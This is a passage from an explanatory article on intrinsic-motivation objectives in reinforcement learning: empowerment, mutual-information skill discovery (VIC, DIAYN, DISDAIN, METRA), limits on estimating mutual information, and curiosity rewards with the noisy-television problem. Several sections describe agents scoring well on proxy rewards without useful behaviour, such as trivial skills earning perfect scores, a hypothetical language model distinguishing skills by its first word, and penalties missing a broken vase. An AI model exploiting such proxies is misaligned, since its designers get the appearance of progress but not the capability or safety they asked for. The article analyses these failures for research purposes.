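| Trace of the Gramian | Sum of the eigenvalues | 2 | 9 | 9.01 |
| Determinant | Volume reachable with one unit of energy | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |
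| Smallest eigenvalue | Ease of moving in the hardest direction | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |

*On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (2014) interprets the trace as average controllability over all directions and the smallest eigenvalue as the worst case. The third machine passes the rank test, but moving its tool one unit north takes 100 units of energy. The empowerment calculation assigns no power to that direction until the power budget reaches about 100.

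Pasqualetti and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which nodes of a network to control: maximising the trace, choosing at random, and their own method, which splits the network into clusters and controls the nodes on the boundaries. They tested these on a power grid with 118 nodes, a social network with 86 and an epidemic model on a network with 105. The smallest eigenvalue was largest with their own method. Maximising the trace is easy, because a simple formula finds the best nodes, but they point out that the resulting system may not even be controllable. In ring-shaped networks, every node contributes the same amount to the trace, so maximising it is no better than choosing at random.

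The smallest eigenvalue has the opposite weakness, because it depends on the direction that is hardest to control, even if nobody needs that direction. In a large network, an operator rarely needs to control every direction, as *Heterogeneity of Central Nodes Explains the Benefits of Time-Varying Control in Complex Dynamical Networks* (2016) argues in defence of the trace. If the tool on the table only has to move east-west, the second machine is the better one. Controllability is therefore also a proxy, since it treats every direction as equally worth having, and neither measure accounts for which directions are useful.

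### Sensors and noise

Changing only the sensors can raise the first machine's empowerment to the second's. Suppose an engineer replaces the first machine's east-west sensor with one whose errors are a third as large and removes its north-south sensor. Relative to the noise, the squared gains become 9 and 0, and empowerment rises from 1 bit to 2.12. The Gramian doesn't change, because it describes only how inputs move the system, and the motors and table are the same as before.

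Salge and colleagues intend empowerment to depend on sensing because, they argue, an agent can only reproduce an influence it can perceive. This is reasonable, but it means that empowerment may rise when an agent perceives more finely, even if it has no more control.

Empowerment also depends on where the noise enters. Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, calculate empowerment for linear systems with both sensor noise and noise that disturbs the system as it moves. Suppose the unit noise on the two machines comes from the motors, and the sensors are perfect. A strong motor then amplifies its own noise along with the signal, so its strength gives no advantage. The first machine still has 1 bit, but the second drops to 0.79, so the ranking reverses even though the power budget is the same. With noise of this kind,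 empowerment depends only on the power, the noise level and the number of directions the agent can move.

Very precise sensors cause a different problem, because making a sensor ten times as precise adds about 3.3 bits of empowerment per direction, however small the movements are. If the arm described earlier moves within a single millimetre along one line, and its sensor is accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre, it has about 10 bits of empowerment. A vehicle that moves about 10 metres in each of two directions, with a position sensor accurate to a metre, has 6.7 bits. The arm scores higher because it has more distinguishable outcomes, though hardly anybody would care which of them occurred.

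### Balancing without a task reward

The same sensitivity to amplification explains one of empowerment's best results. Researchers have repeatedly found that agents maximising empowerment move to unstable positions and balance there, even without a reward for balancing. In the usual example, a pendulum with a weak motor, gravity amplifies a small push near the top but pulls the pendulum back near the bottom. For a pendulum one metre long and pushes spread over one second, the linear approximation gives a squared gain about 40 times as large near the top as near the bottom. If sensor noise and power give the hanging pendulum 1 bit of empowerment, the upright one has about 3.5 bits. An agent that seeks empowerment will therefore swing the pendulum up and keep it there.

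*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) extends the calculation of empowerment to nonlinear systems by measuring how strongly later states respond to small pushes. This links empowerment to Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast small differences between two trajectories grow.

Impressively, one formula can produce balancing without mentioning balance. But the formula cannot represent whether anyone wants the unstable position. An agent with the same equations and a heavy load on a rigid arm would swing the load overhead, where it would fall if the motor failed. The result also depends on the noise being mostly in the sensors. If all the noise came in through the motor, gravity would amplify it as much as the pushes, and both positions would score the same.

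### The choice of horizon

In their linear example, Tiomkin and colleagues find that empowerment levels off as the control signal gets longer, because the effects of early inputs fade. Some systems therefore have a natural horizon, beyond which earlier inputs no longer matter. Its length depends on how quickly the effects fade.

In other worlds, where the agent goes depends on the horizon the designer chooses. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues put a wall with one narrow opening across a small grid. When the opening is near a corner and the horizon is short, empowerment is highest in the middle of each half. With a longer horizon but the same world and sensors, it is highest at the opening, from which the agent can quickly get to either side.

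At very long horizons, nearly every cell has the same empowerment, as in the maze described earlier. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing a single horizon by summing empowerment over many, giving longer ones less weight. Their agents' performance depended strongly on the horizon when they used only one, but hardly at all on how fast the weights declined when they used many.

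### Empowerment as preparation for unknown tasks

If an agent's future task is still unknown, the target might be readiness for any task. Ji and colleagues prove a result that supports using empowerment in this case. They assume that the world has finitely many states and that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The agent learns its skills first, then sees the rewards and picks its best skill. If the rewards are suitably scaled, the average reward of that best skill is at least about half the skills' effective empowerment in nats.

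However, a guaranteed minimum doesn't ensure that empowerment ranks starting states in the right order. Suppose the agent can reliably reach either of two places from one state. From another, it can aim for any of three places, but it reaches the chosen one only 84% of the time and each of the other two 8% of the time. The first state has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 0.79. If the rewards have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best skill earns 0.56 on average from the first state and 0.64 from the second. The extra option is worth more than the lost reliability, but empowerment ranks the second state lower. Ji and colleagues give a counterexample of the same form and show that the guarantee fails if rewards vary mainly in places that the agent can't control well.

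Schneider and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world. They calculated the empowerment of every cell, trained agents to seek high values, and then trained the same agents to reach particular goals. With REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that learns from the total reward of whole episodes, the pre-trained agents needed clearly less experience to learn their goals than agents that started from scratch. The advantage was smaller with an actor-critic method, which also learns to predict future rewards. With DQN, which learns the value of each action, pre-training made learning somewhat faster and improved final performance. Pre-training did not clearly help PPO, a more advanced actor-critic method, but it did no harm. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the results differ because pre-training makes learning less noisy, which PPO and DQN already do in other ways.

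They also compared two kinds of pre-training. One trained agents to go to states with high potential empowerment, and the other trained them on the action choices that achieve the maximum mutual information in each state. Both worked better than training from scratch, and seeking high-empowerment states worked best.

This is evidence that empowerment can help with later tasks, but the conditions were favourable. The goals were spread over every cell of a small grid, which is close to the situation in the theorem, where no state is special. The comparison was also with untrained agents, so simpler pre-training, such as learning to walk to the middle of the grid, might have helped as much.

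### Seeking empowerment in larger worlds

Most of these results come from worlds small enough for exact calculation. *Scaling Empowered Agents*, by Ji and colleagues, uses learned skills to go beyond such worlds. Its agent has two policies. The first carries out skills, and a classifier, a decoder like the one described earlier, guesses each skill's label from the starting state and a later one. If the classifier succeeds, the agent can produce many distinct outcomes from that starting state, so its average score over several skills estimates the state's potential empowerment. The second policy receives this estimate as its reward and learns to go to states where it is high.

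In each episode, the agent follows the second policy for 100 steps, then runs a skill from wherever it ends up. This order lets the agent practise its skills in the places the second policy visits. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies separately, the second policy no longer reached the centre of the arena in one task and no longer reached the blocks reliably in another.

Their most complex test was the survival game Crafter, which has 17 actions and a list of 22 achievements. The agent reached 7 or 8 achievements per episode with no reward for any of them, against about 5.5 for the best earlier exploration method with the same amount of training. It collected wood, built a crafting table and made tools. It also fought off enemies and, in some episodes, built a shelter from plants and tables. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but didn't learn the more complex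 crafting.

However, the achievement counts don't closely follow the empowerment estimates. Ji and colleagues begin training with a simplified reward to get good exploration, then gradually change it into a proper lower bound on empowerment. The agent reached more than 9 achievements, the most of any version, when they kept the simplified reward throughout, although its values no longer estimated empowerment. It reached far fewer when they used the proper bound from the start. So some of the success in Crafter comes from the exploration that the training method encourages, and it is hard to tell how much comes from seeking empowerment.

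Ji and colleagues also tested three continuous tasks. In the first, a four-legged robot (the "ant") shares an arena with a ball, and empowerment covers all 42 variables, including the robot's joint angles and the ball's position. The robot went to the middle of the arena and stayed there until a skill took over. In the second, empowerment covers only the ball's position, and the robot moved close to the ball and then kicked it in different directions. In the third, a gripper learned to wait behind three blocks, where its skills could knock them about. Two earlier methods for estimating empowerment did worse on all three tasks, though Ji and colleagues had to write their own versions of both because no complete public code existed.

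Trivial outcomes were a problem in these tasks too. Ji and colleagues add random noise to the classifier's input states to stop it from distinguishing skills by tiny movements. They also restrict the form of the classifier. With a more flexible classifier, the skills in the ball task barely moved the ball, which reached 280 of the arena's 576 squares over all of training, compared with 539 with the restricted one. In the task with all 42 variables, the flexible classifier gave higher empowerment estimates but worse behaviour, although they caution that estimates from different versions aren't directly comparable.

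### Whose goals the chosen variables express

In Crafter, restricting empowerment to the agent's inventory leaves the classifier with only 12 variables, while the policies see everything. Leaving out the agent's health is sensible, for the reason given earlier, but it is a judgement about what is worth controlling. The two tasks with the ant show how much such a judgement can decide. With all 42 variables the robot goes to the middle, and with two it goes to the ball. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because in the second task the robot also starts much closer to the ball.)

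Choosing the inventory as what the agent learns to control also helps it on the test. Several of the 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or stone and making a pickaxe or a sword, directly change what the agent is carrying, so learning to control the inventory is partly learning to score well. The ablations in *Scaling Empowered Agents* vary the training method but not this choice, so they don't show how many achievements an agent would reach with empowerment over everything it can observe.

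A list of variables is still far less specific than a task reward. The designer didn't tell the agent to build a table before making a tool, to collect particular items, or to kick the ball in a particular direction. Writing rewards for all of that would take much more work and leave more room for mistakes. Some choice is also unavoidable, because the sensors, the noise level and the horizon already determine which outcomes count. Choosing the variables openly at least lets other people see the choice and disagree with it.

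Still, the agent now depends on its designer's goals, and freedom from them was much of empowerment's original appeal. In terms of the two machines, leaving a variable out sets its gain to zero, and a zero gain does not lower the score. The Crafter agent has a reason to stay alive, since a dead agent controls nothing, but no reason to be healthier than survival requires.

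## Learned estimates of empowerment and of skills

In a maze of 100 cells, a computer can calculate empowerment exactly by trying every short action sequence. This is infeasible for a robot that sees through a camera, so researchers train a neural network to estimate how much the robot's choices determine where it ends up, and use the estimate as the robot's reward. The network learns only from places the robot visits, so the robot's behaviour affects how accurate the estimate is.

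### The variational lower bound

Suppose a label $z$ selects the agent's skill and $s$ is the state in which the skill ends. Their mutual information, the average drop in uncertainty about the label on seeing $s$, is

$$I(Z;S) = H(Z) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid s)\big]$$

The designer chooses the label probabilities, so $H(Z)$ is no problem. The difficulty is $p(z \mid s)$, the true probability that skill $z$ was running if the agent ended in $s$, because it depends on what all the other skills do. Barber and Agakov (2004) replaced it with a guess $q(z \mid s)$, which comes from a decoder. Writing $\log p$ as $\log q + \log (p/q)$ and taking averages gives

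$$I(Z;S) = \underbrace{H(Z) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z \mid s)\big]}_{\text{variational lower bound}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]}_{\text{shortfall}}$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average of $\log(p/q)$ under the true probabilities $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only if $p$ and $q$ agree. The first part therefore never exceeds the mutual information, and it falls short by exactly the decoder's average error.

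For example, if four equally likely skills each lead to a different room, the mutual information between skill and room is 2 bits. A decoder that gives the right label a probability of 70% in every room produces an estimate of $2 + \log_2 0.7 = 1.49$ bits. A decoder that is perfect in three rooms but gives the right label a probability of only 1% in the fourth produces an estimate of 0.34 bits. Because the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, one room where the decoder is confidently wrong can reduce the estimate to a small fraction of the agent's actual control.

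Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, turned the bound into a training method, usually shortened to VIC. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a label $z$ at random and keep it for the whole episode.
2. Let the agent act under that label until it stops, in some state $s$.
3. Give the agent the reward $\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$.
4. Adjust the decoder to give $z$ a higher probability in $s$, and adjust the policy to earn more reward.

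With 30 equally likely labels, the reward is close to $\log_2 30 = 4.9$ bits if the decoder gives the correct label a probability near 1, and zero if it gives every label the same probability. An average reward of 3 bits means the decoder can tell apart roughly eight skills. In an early test on a grid where the agent was pushed at random after one move in five, the 30 skills ended in different, compact patches of the grid after training.

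An agent can raise this reward by making its skills more distinct, which increases the mutual information, or by ending up in states where the decoder is already accurate, which only reduces the shortfall.

### When the shortfall changes the choice

As in the earlier example of two rooms, an agent can pick the worse of two places because its estimate is more accurate there. Suppose it has eight skills. From state A, they lead to eight different outcomes, so A offers 3 bits. From state B, they lead to only four outcomes, with two skills leading to each, so B offers 2 bits and no decoder could assign the correct skill a probability above 50% on average. After a lot of practice around B, the decoder assigns the correct skill a probability of 47%, which gives an estimate of 1.9 bits. Around A, it assigns the correct skill only 29%, which gives an estimate of 1.2 bits, so the agent goes to B.

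More practice around A would fix the estimate, but the agent practises where its estimates are high. The agent in *Scaling Empowered Agents* faces the same risk because it runs its skills wherever its second policy takes it. Gregor and colleagues recognised in 2016 that an agent should look for states where it will have the most control *after* learning, rather than the most control now. Control after learning is much harder to estimate, because the agent has to predict the result of practice it hasn't done yet.

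### Decoders penalise new states

The same problem appears on a smaller scale every time an agent explores. In a new state the decoder usually guesses the wrong label, so the agent gets little reward and learns to avoid that state. Gregor and colleagues noticed that their method described familiar regions well but did not seem to push the agent into new ones.

Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, measured how much this limits skill learning. Their test world had four connected rooms with 104 cells in total, and the agent started each 20-step episode in a corner. It could reach 103 of the cells and had 128 labels, so it could in principle learn 103 distinct skills, or 6.7 bits. Agents trained on the ordinary reward never exceeded 30 skills, or 4.9 bits, and barely left the first room.

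The ordinary reward is reduced by a decoder's uncertainty equally whether that uncertainty is irreducible, because two skills end in the same state, or reducible, because the decoder has seen too few examples. Strouse and colleagues separate the two by training several decoders, which agree in familiar states but often disagree in new ones. The agent receives a bonus for disagreement, equal to the entropy of the decoders' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. For example, if one decoder gives two skills probabilities of 90% and 10% and another gives them 10% and 90%, the average prediction is 50-50, which has 1 bit of entropy. Each individual prediction has 0.47 bits, so the bonus is 0.53 bits. If both decoders predict 50-50, the bonus is zero.

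With this bonus, called DISDAIN, agents explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills. The best runs reached about 90 skills, only 0.2 bits below the maximum. A simpler bonus for rarely visited cells did about as well. The extra skills were useful, because agents with more skills could reach more of the cells the experimenters picked as goals.

Counting visits is impractical in worlds with huge numbers of states, so Strouse and colleagues compared DISDAIN with random network distillation, a popular bonus for unfamiliar observations, on 57 Atari games. DISDAIN increased the number of skills across the games. Random network distillation hardly helped, and its best weight was roughly zero. Strouse and colleagues suggest that it suits fixed task rewards better than a skill reward that changes whenever the decoder does. Training several decoders without the DISDAIN bonus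 also helped very little.

The DISDAIN bonus fades as the decoders come to agree, which leaves the original bound as the reward. This helps accuracy, but *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) points out that the first skills to reach a new area use up the bonus there, so skills still stuck near the start get no bonus for following. *AMPED* (2025) lists many later attempts to fix this problem with different rewards, network designs or exploration strategies.

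### Noise and implicit skills

A fixed list of labels limits how many skills an agent can learn, and Gregor and colleagues found the labelled version hard to train with neural networks. They therefore proposed a second version without labels, which treats each complete trajectory of states and actions as its own skill. A network uses the final observation to predict each action that led to it. The agent earns a reward for an action if the final observation makes that action easier to predict.

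This version worked much better. In a 25-by-25 grid with four rooms, its estimate reached 6.0 nats, equivalent to about 403 different end states. In another test, the agent could change which two handwritten digits appeared on a screen but not the handwriting. There the estimate reached 4.6 nats, equivalent to 99.5 of the 100 possible combinations, even though billions of images were possible. In noisy grids, agents that reacted to what they observed did far better than agents that committed to their actions in advance. In the largest grid, the estimate was equivalent to 45.9 end states for agents that reacted and 4.7 for agents that committed. Salge and colleagues guessed that this difference would usually be small, which looks wrong for noisy worlds.

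Noise also exposes a flaw in the reward, as Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, showed. If a trajectory counts as a skill, its mutual information with the final state $s_f$ has two parts. Writing $\tau_t$ for the history up to step $t$, it is

$$I = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \left[\log\frac{p(a_t \mid \tau_t, s_f)}{p(a_t \mid \tau_t)} + \log\frac{p(s_{t+1} \mid \tau_t, a_t, s_f)}{p(s_{t+1} \mid \tau_t, a_t)}\right]$$

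The first part concerns the agent's actions and the second concerns the environment's response. The VIC reward contains only the first. This makes no difference in a deterministic world, where the second part is zero, but in a random world it biases the reward, and the error builds up over long trajectories.

Kwon tested this on a line, a grid and a branching tree. All versions quickly reached the maximum without noise, but the original method settled on worse solutions when there was noise, such as a 30% chance of moving the wrong way on the line. The clearest test was a grid with 35 rooms, where each move failed 30% of the time. The original method did not reach the distant rooms. Kwon then added a reward of 100 for one special room and 1 for any other. The original method learned to enter the nearest room, while a corrected version headed for the special room and entered a nearby one if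 failed moves had put the special room out of reach.

Kwon's correction trains a model to predict the next state with and without knowledge of the final state, and adds the missing part to the reward. One version requires knowing the number of states, and a more practical version approximates the probabilities with a mixture of bell curves. Neither version still gives a lower bound, so either estimate can be too high as well as too low.

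The corrected quantity also counts randomness as control, which the original did not. A trajectory includes the results of chance and always determines the final state, so its mutual information with the final state equals the final state's entropy. Kwon measured empowerment this way in the experiments. Suppose the agent on the noisy line takes one step, left or right with equal probability. The corrected measure gives 1 bit, the entropy of the final state. But the agent goes the wrong way 30% of the time, so its actual empowerment is 0.12 bits, which is also the average of the uncorrected reward if the network guesses perfectly. On the slippery floor from the first grid example, the corrected measure would give 2.32 bits even though the agent has no control.

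So the correction removes a bias, but only relative to a definition that counts luck as control. The corrected agent still did better with a task reward in the 35-room world, perhaps just because credit for chance outcomes encouraged it to travel further.

### How much information a sample can certify

Some estimates are out of reach for any method, however good its decoder. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider methods that produce a lower bound from $N$ samples and are right at least 99% of the time, whatever the probabilities behind the samples. They prove that, for $N$ of at least 50, such a method will with at least 96% probability give a result no higher than

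$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

A million samples can therefore certify at most about 33 nats. Certifying 100 nats would take more than $10^{20}$ samples.

The reason resembles the birthday problem. If $N$ samples contain no repeats, the variable may have infinitely many values or only some multiple of $N^2$, because repeats would be unlikely in both cases. A method that must almost never overestimate the entropy has to allow for the smaller number, so it can report at most about $2 \ln N$, the entropy of a variable with $N^2$ equally likely values.

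McAllester and Stratos also compared estimators on artificial data with a true mutual information of 106 nats, using 128 samples per training step. A contrastive estimator, which learns to distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones, stopped at 4.85 nats, which is $\ln 128$. Other lower-bound methods gave between 10 and 62 nats, some of them very unstably. Their own method estimates two entropies separately and subtracts one from the other. It gave 104 nats, but its estimate is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound.

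The theorem's limit matters less for labelled skills than for implicit skills, where the number of possible trajectories is enormous. With 128 labels, the mutual information cannot exceed 4.85 nats, which is below the theorem's limit even for 50 samples. The designer also knows the entropy of the labels, so the only unknown in the bound is the decoder's average log score, which can be estimated well from modest data. If the decoder never gives a label a probability below about 1 in 22,000, then 10,000 fresh runs are enough to estimate that average to within 0.16 nats with 99% confidence.

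Measuring the bound precisely doesn't reveal the shortfall, so a low value can mean either that the skills overlap or that the decoder is poor. A high value is much more informative. With 128 labels, the maximum is 7 bits, so an accurate reading of 6.8 bits shows that the skills are within 0.2 bits of it.

### Perfect scores for trivial skills

Useless skills can still get a perfect score. VIC compares the label with the state where a skill ends, while DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need", 2019) compares it with every state along the way. Suppose a four-legged robot has eight skills, each of which makes it stand still with one knee bent at a slightly different angle. A decoder that sees the joint angles can identify the skill every time, so the robot gets the full 3 bits, the same as it would for eight skills that each walk 10 metres in a different direction.

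Once the decoder can identify the skill with certainty, walking further can't raise the reward. It can even lower it for a while, because the decoder hasn't been trained on places further away. The reward therefore gives the robot no incentive to leave or to gather evidence about the rest of its world. *COLLIE* (2026) still cites such static behaviour as a central weakness of mutual information as a reward for skills.

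More labels solve this in a small world with separate cells. In a corridor of 101 cells, an agent with 101 labels has to use every cell to get the maximum, if it can reach them all. But a robot's joints move continuously, so with precise sensors it can always find more angles to distinguish within a small range, like the arm that moves within a single millimetre.

Engineers therefore add restrictions by hand. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) still trains on the variational bound, but gives each of several decoders a different part of the robot's observations and adds separate penalties for bouncing, tilting and high motor torque. *UpSkill* (2026) applies mutual-information skills to language models to get different kinds of answers to the same problem, and connects the reward to the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct. Trivial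 differences could be a problem there too. If a model began its answer with a different word for each label, a decoder that read the whole text could identify the label even if the reasoning was always the same.

Penalties based on mutual information can miss side effects in a similar way. DUSDi (2024) rewards mutual information between a skill's label and the variables the skill should control, and penalises mutual information between the label and all other variables. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) shows that this does not always prevent side effects. Suppose each skill sets a lamp to a different colour, but every skill also breaks the same vase. The vase ends up broken whichever skill runs, so its state carries no information about the label and the penalty is zero.

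### Rewarding distance

Another response is to reward skills for how far apart they take the agent. Two influential methods of this kind are LSD, from 2022, and METRA, from 2024. Both learn a map $\phi$ that turns each state into a point, and give every label $z$ a direction. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the reward

$$\big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)^{\top} z$$

The total over an episode is how far the agent has travelled on the map in the direction of its label. Without a restriction, the map could stretch a tiny movement into a huge one. LSD limits the distance between two states on the map to the distance between the states themselves, and METRA limits the distance moved on the map in each time step to 1.

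Suppose an agent starts in the middle of the 101-cell corridor with two labels, one for left and one for right. If each skill takes a single step in its own direction, a decoder can identify the label perfectly, which gives 1 bit. Walking to the ends would also give 1 bit. Under METRA, with the cells spaced one unit apart on the map, the reward is 1 for a single step and 50 for walking to the end.

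METRA's formal justification replaces mutual information with the *Wasserstein dependency measure*. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the actual joint distribution of labels and states and the distribution that would result if the two were independent. The Wasserstein measure is instead the average distance that probability would have to move to turn the first distribution into the second. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) proposed it partly because certifying a large mutual information takes exponentially many samples. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) treats methods that maximise distance as a separate family and says they explore more broadly.

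Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, argue that mutual information explains most of METRA's success after all. They first observe that METRA's actual training procedure limits the squared distance per step only on average, so individual steps can be longer than 1. They then compare this with a contrastive lower bound on the mutual information between the label and a step. Writing $\Delta$ for $\phi(s') - \phi(s)$ and $z'$ for a label drawn at random, the bound is

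$$I(S,S';Z) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^{\top} z\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{z'}\, e^{\Delta^{\top} z'}\Big]$$

The first term is METRA's reward. METRA spreads its labels evenly over directions in $d$ dimensions, so for small steps the logarithm in the second term is roughly $\|\Delta\|^2 / 2d$. METRA's limit penalises the same squared distance, so the map METRA learns approximately maximises mutual information.

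The argument works less well for the policy. METRA rewards the agent with only the first term of the bound and leaves out the second, a subtracted term that grows with the distance moved. Zheng and colleagues call this second term an anti-exploration term and find that leaving it out is important for exploration. Their own method, contrastive successor features, also leaves it out and is simpler than METRA, yet performs about as well on six continuous control tasks. The reply therefore makes a good case for using mutual information to learn the map, but it is a much weaker defence of DIAYN's reward, because the policy that explores well is trained to maximise a different quantity.

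Distance is also a proxy. Under METRA's rule, pressing a nearby switch that lights up a whole building should earn no more reward than a step sideways, because both take one time step, and far less than a long walk to an empty corner. *COLLIE* describes recent attempts to reduce unnecessary exploration by giving the agent prior knowledge about which behaviour matters. The agent then depends more on its designer's goals, as with the choice of variables in Crafter.

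### Which optimal policies the skills include

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) works out what an agent would learn in a world with finitely many states if it could maximise the mutual information between labels and states exactly. The analysis again uses the flat-sided shape of achievable visit frequencies, this time counting only states, not actions. For every reward that depends only on the state, one of the shape's corners is optimal, and each corner is optimal for some such reward.

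They prove that every skill learned in this way lies at a corner, so every skill is the best policy for some task. But in general the skills don't cover all the corners, however many labels the designer provides, so some tasks have a best policy that is not among the skills.

Suppose a shuttle has three buttons, and each press sends it to one of three rooms at random. The last column shows how far each button's pattern of destinations is from the average pattern of the learned skills.

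| Button | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | KL divergence from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.31 nats |
| 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.31 nats |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.04 nats |

Mutual information is highest if half the skills always press button 1 and the other half always press button 2, which gives an average distribution of 45%, 45% and 10% across the three rooms. Button 3 produces a distribution too close to that average to be worth including, so no skill uses it. If a later task rewards time in room 3, the best policy is to press button 3 every time, but an agent that can only choose among its learned skills gets half the reward of that policy.

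The news is better for an agent that can adjust its behaviour after it sees the reward. Suppose it starts with a pattern of states $\rho$, learns the reward $r$ and changes to a new pattern $\rho^*$. It pays for the reward it still misses compared with the best policy (its regret), plus the KL divergence between the new pattern and the old one. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, if an adversary picks the reward, the lowest cost any starting pattern can guarantee equals the maximum mutual information:

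$$\min_{\rho}\,\max_{r}\,\min_{\rho^*}\Big[\mathrm{regret}_r(\rho^*) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho)\Big] = \max I(S;Z)$$

The best starting pattern is the average over the skills. From there, the shuttle needs at most 0.31 nats to switch. A shuttle that started by always pressing button 1 could need 1.46 nats, because it might have to switch to button 2. Switching from the average pattern to button 3 takes only 0.04 nats, so the missing skill matters little if the agent can learn it later.

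How well this result holds in practice depends on the adjustment step. Eysenbach and colleagues call their version idealised because the agent changes its pattern exactly and the penalty for changing it ignores the data the agent would need. The theorem also assumes that the agent has already found the maximum, but the agents that barely left the first of the four rooms had not. If a starting pattern leaves out a room entirely, the KL divergence to any pattern that includes the room is infinite, so the theorem gives those agents no guarantee for a task in the other three rooms.

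## Prediction error and novelty as substitutes for information gain

An agent that seeks knowledge instead of control has a harder calculation than a skill decoder, which only chooses among a fixed set of labels. To calculate information gain about the environment, the agent needs a probability for every possible setting of its model's parameters, and a neural network can have millions of parameters. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) add, in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that the agent has to update those probabilities after every step and can only calculate the gain from an action after seeing the result, which is too late for planning. Gaussian processes, which are simpler models, have a formula for the exact probabilities, but the computation needed to train them grows with the cube of the number of observations, so ten times as many observations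 require a thousand times as much computation.

Most researchers therefore reward something easier to compute. *Prediction error* is the distance between what the agent's model predicted and what happened. *Surprise* is higher when the model assigned the outcome a lower probability. Rewards based on *visit counts* are larger for states the agent has rarely seen. All three rewards tend to be high where an agent has a lot to learn, but they can also be high where it has nothing to learn.

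### The two parts of surprise

The surprise of an outcome is minus the logarithm of its predicted probability, so an outcome with a predicted probability of one half carries 1 bit. Before the agent acts, its expected surprise is the entropy of its prediction for the next observation $S'$. If $\Theta$ stands for the unknown parameters of the environment, the definition of mutual information splits this entropy in two:

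$$\underbrace{H(S')}_{\text{expected surprise}} = \underbrace{H(S' \mid \Theta)}_{\text{irreducible uncertainty}} + \underbrace{I(\Theta; S')}_{\text{information gain}}$$

Suppose an agent tosses a coin that it knows to be fair. Every toss gives 1 bit of surprise and no information about the coin's bias. Suppose instead that the bias is unknown, and the agent considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first toss again gives 1 bit of surprise, but about 0.28 bits of that is information about the bias. After ten tosses, five of them heads, the next toss still gives 1 bit of surprise but only 0.06 bits of information. After a hundred, half of them heads, the information falls to 0.007 bits. An agent rewarded for surprise therefore has no reason to prefer the unknown coin to the fair one, or to stop tossing.

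In a deterministic environment that the model can represent, the true parameters determine every outcome. The irreducible part of expected surprise is then zero, so expected surprise equals information gain. Maximising expected surprise also maximises information gain if the irreducible part is the same for every option, because adding a constant doesn't change which option scores highest. If the model can't represent the environment, some error remains however much data the agent collects.

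Many methods use squared prediction error instead of surprise. It splits in a similar way, into the variance of the outcome and the squared distance between the prediction and the average outcome. In a deterministic world only the second part remains, and it shrinks to zero as the model learns. But its size depends on the units, so a poster that fills the camera image can produce far larger errors than a small dial, even if the model could learn more from the dial.

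### The noisy television

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its model's prediction errors. The usual example of the problem with this is a television showing static. No model can predict the next frame, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), random environments soon exposed this weakness, and Schmidhuber suggested, also in 1991, rewarding errors that shrink over time instead.

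Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put the television into an agent's environment. They had first trained agents in 54 environments with prediction error as the only reward. The agents did surprisingly well, scoring more points than random play in 70% or 75% of 48 Atari games, depending on how they processed the images. Dying sent an agent back to the start of the game, which its model already predicted well, so agents learned to stay alive. Burda and colleagues suggest that games are designed so that seeking new things also earns points. If so, games would be an unusually favourable test.

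They tested the effect of a television in a 3D maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. When its only reward was for reaching the goal, it never got there. When they added prediction error to the reward, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Their graphs show that learning slowed drastically, though they don't give a figure for the slowdown. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training.

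One earlier fix trains a network to infer, from the images before and after a step, which action the agent took. The agent then measures prediction error only on the features this network uses, which should leave out whatever the agent can't affect. This handles noise the agent can't control, such as leaves moving in the wind. It fails for noise the agent can switch on, as it can here with the remote control, because the television then responds to the agent's actions.

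Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured this failure in a version of Mountain Car, a standard task in which agents drive a car in a valley. They counted how many of 100 combinations of position and speed each agent visited. Agents using these action-related features visited 91% of them. Hou and colleagues then added an action that froze the car and replaced the true observation with random numbers, and coverage fell to 13%.

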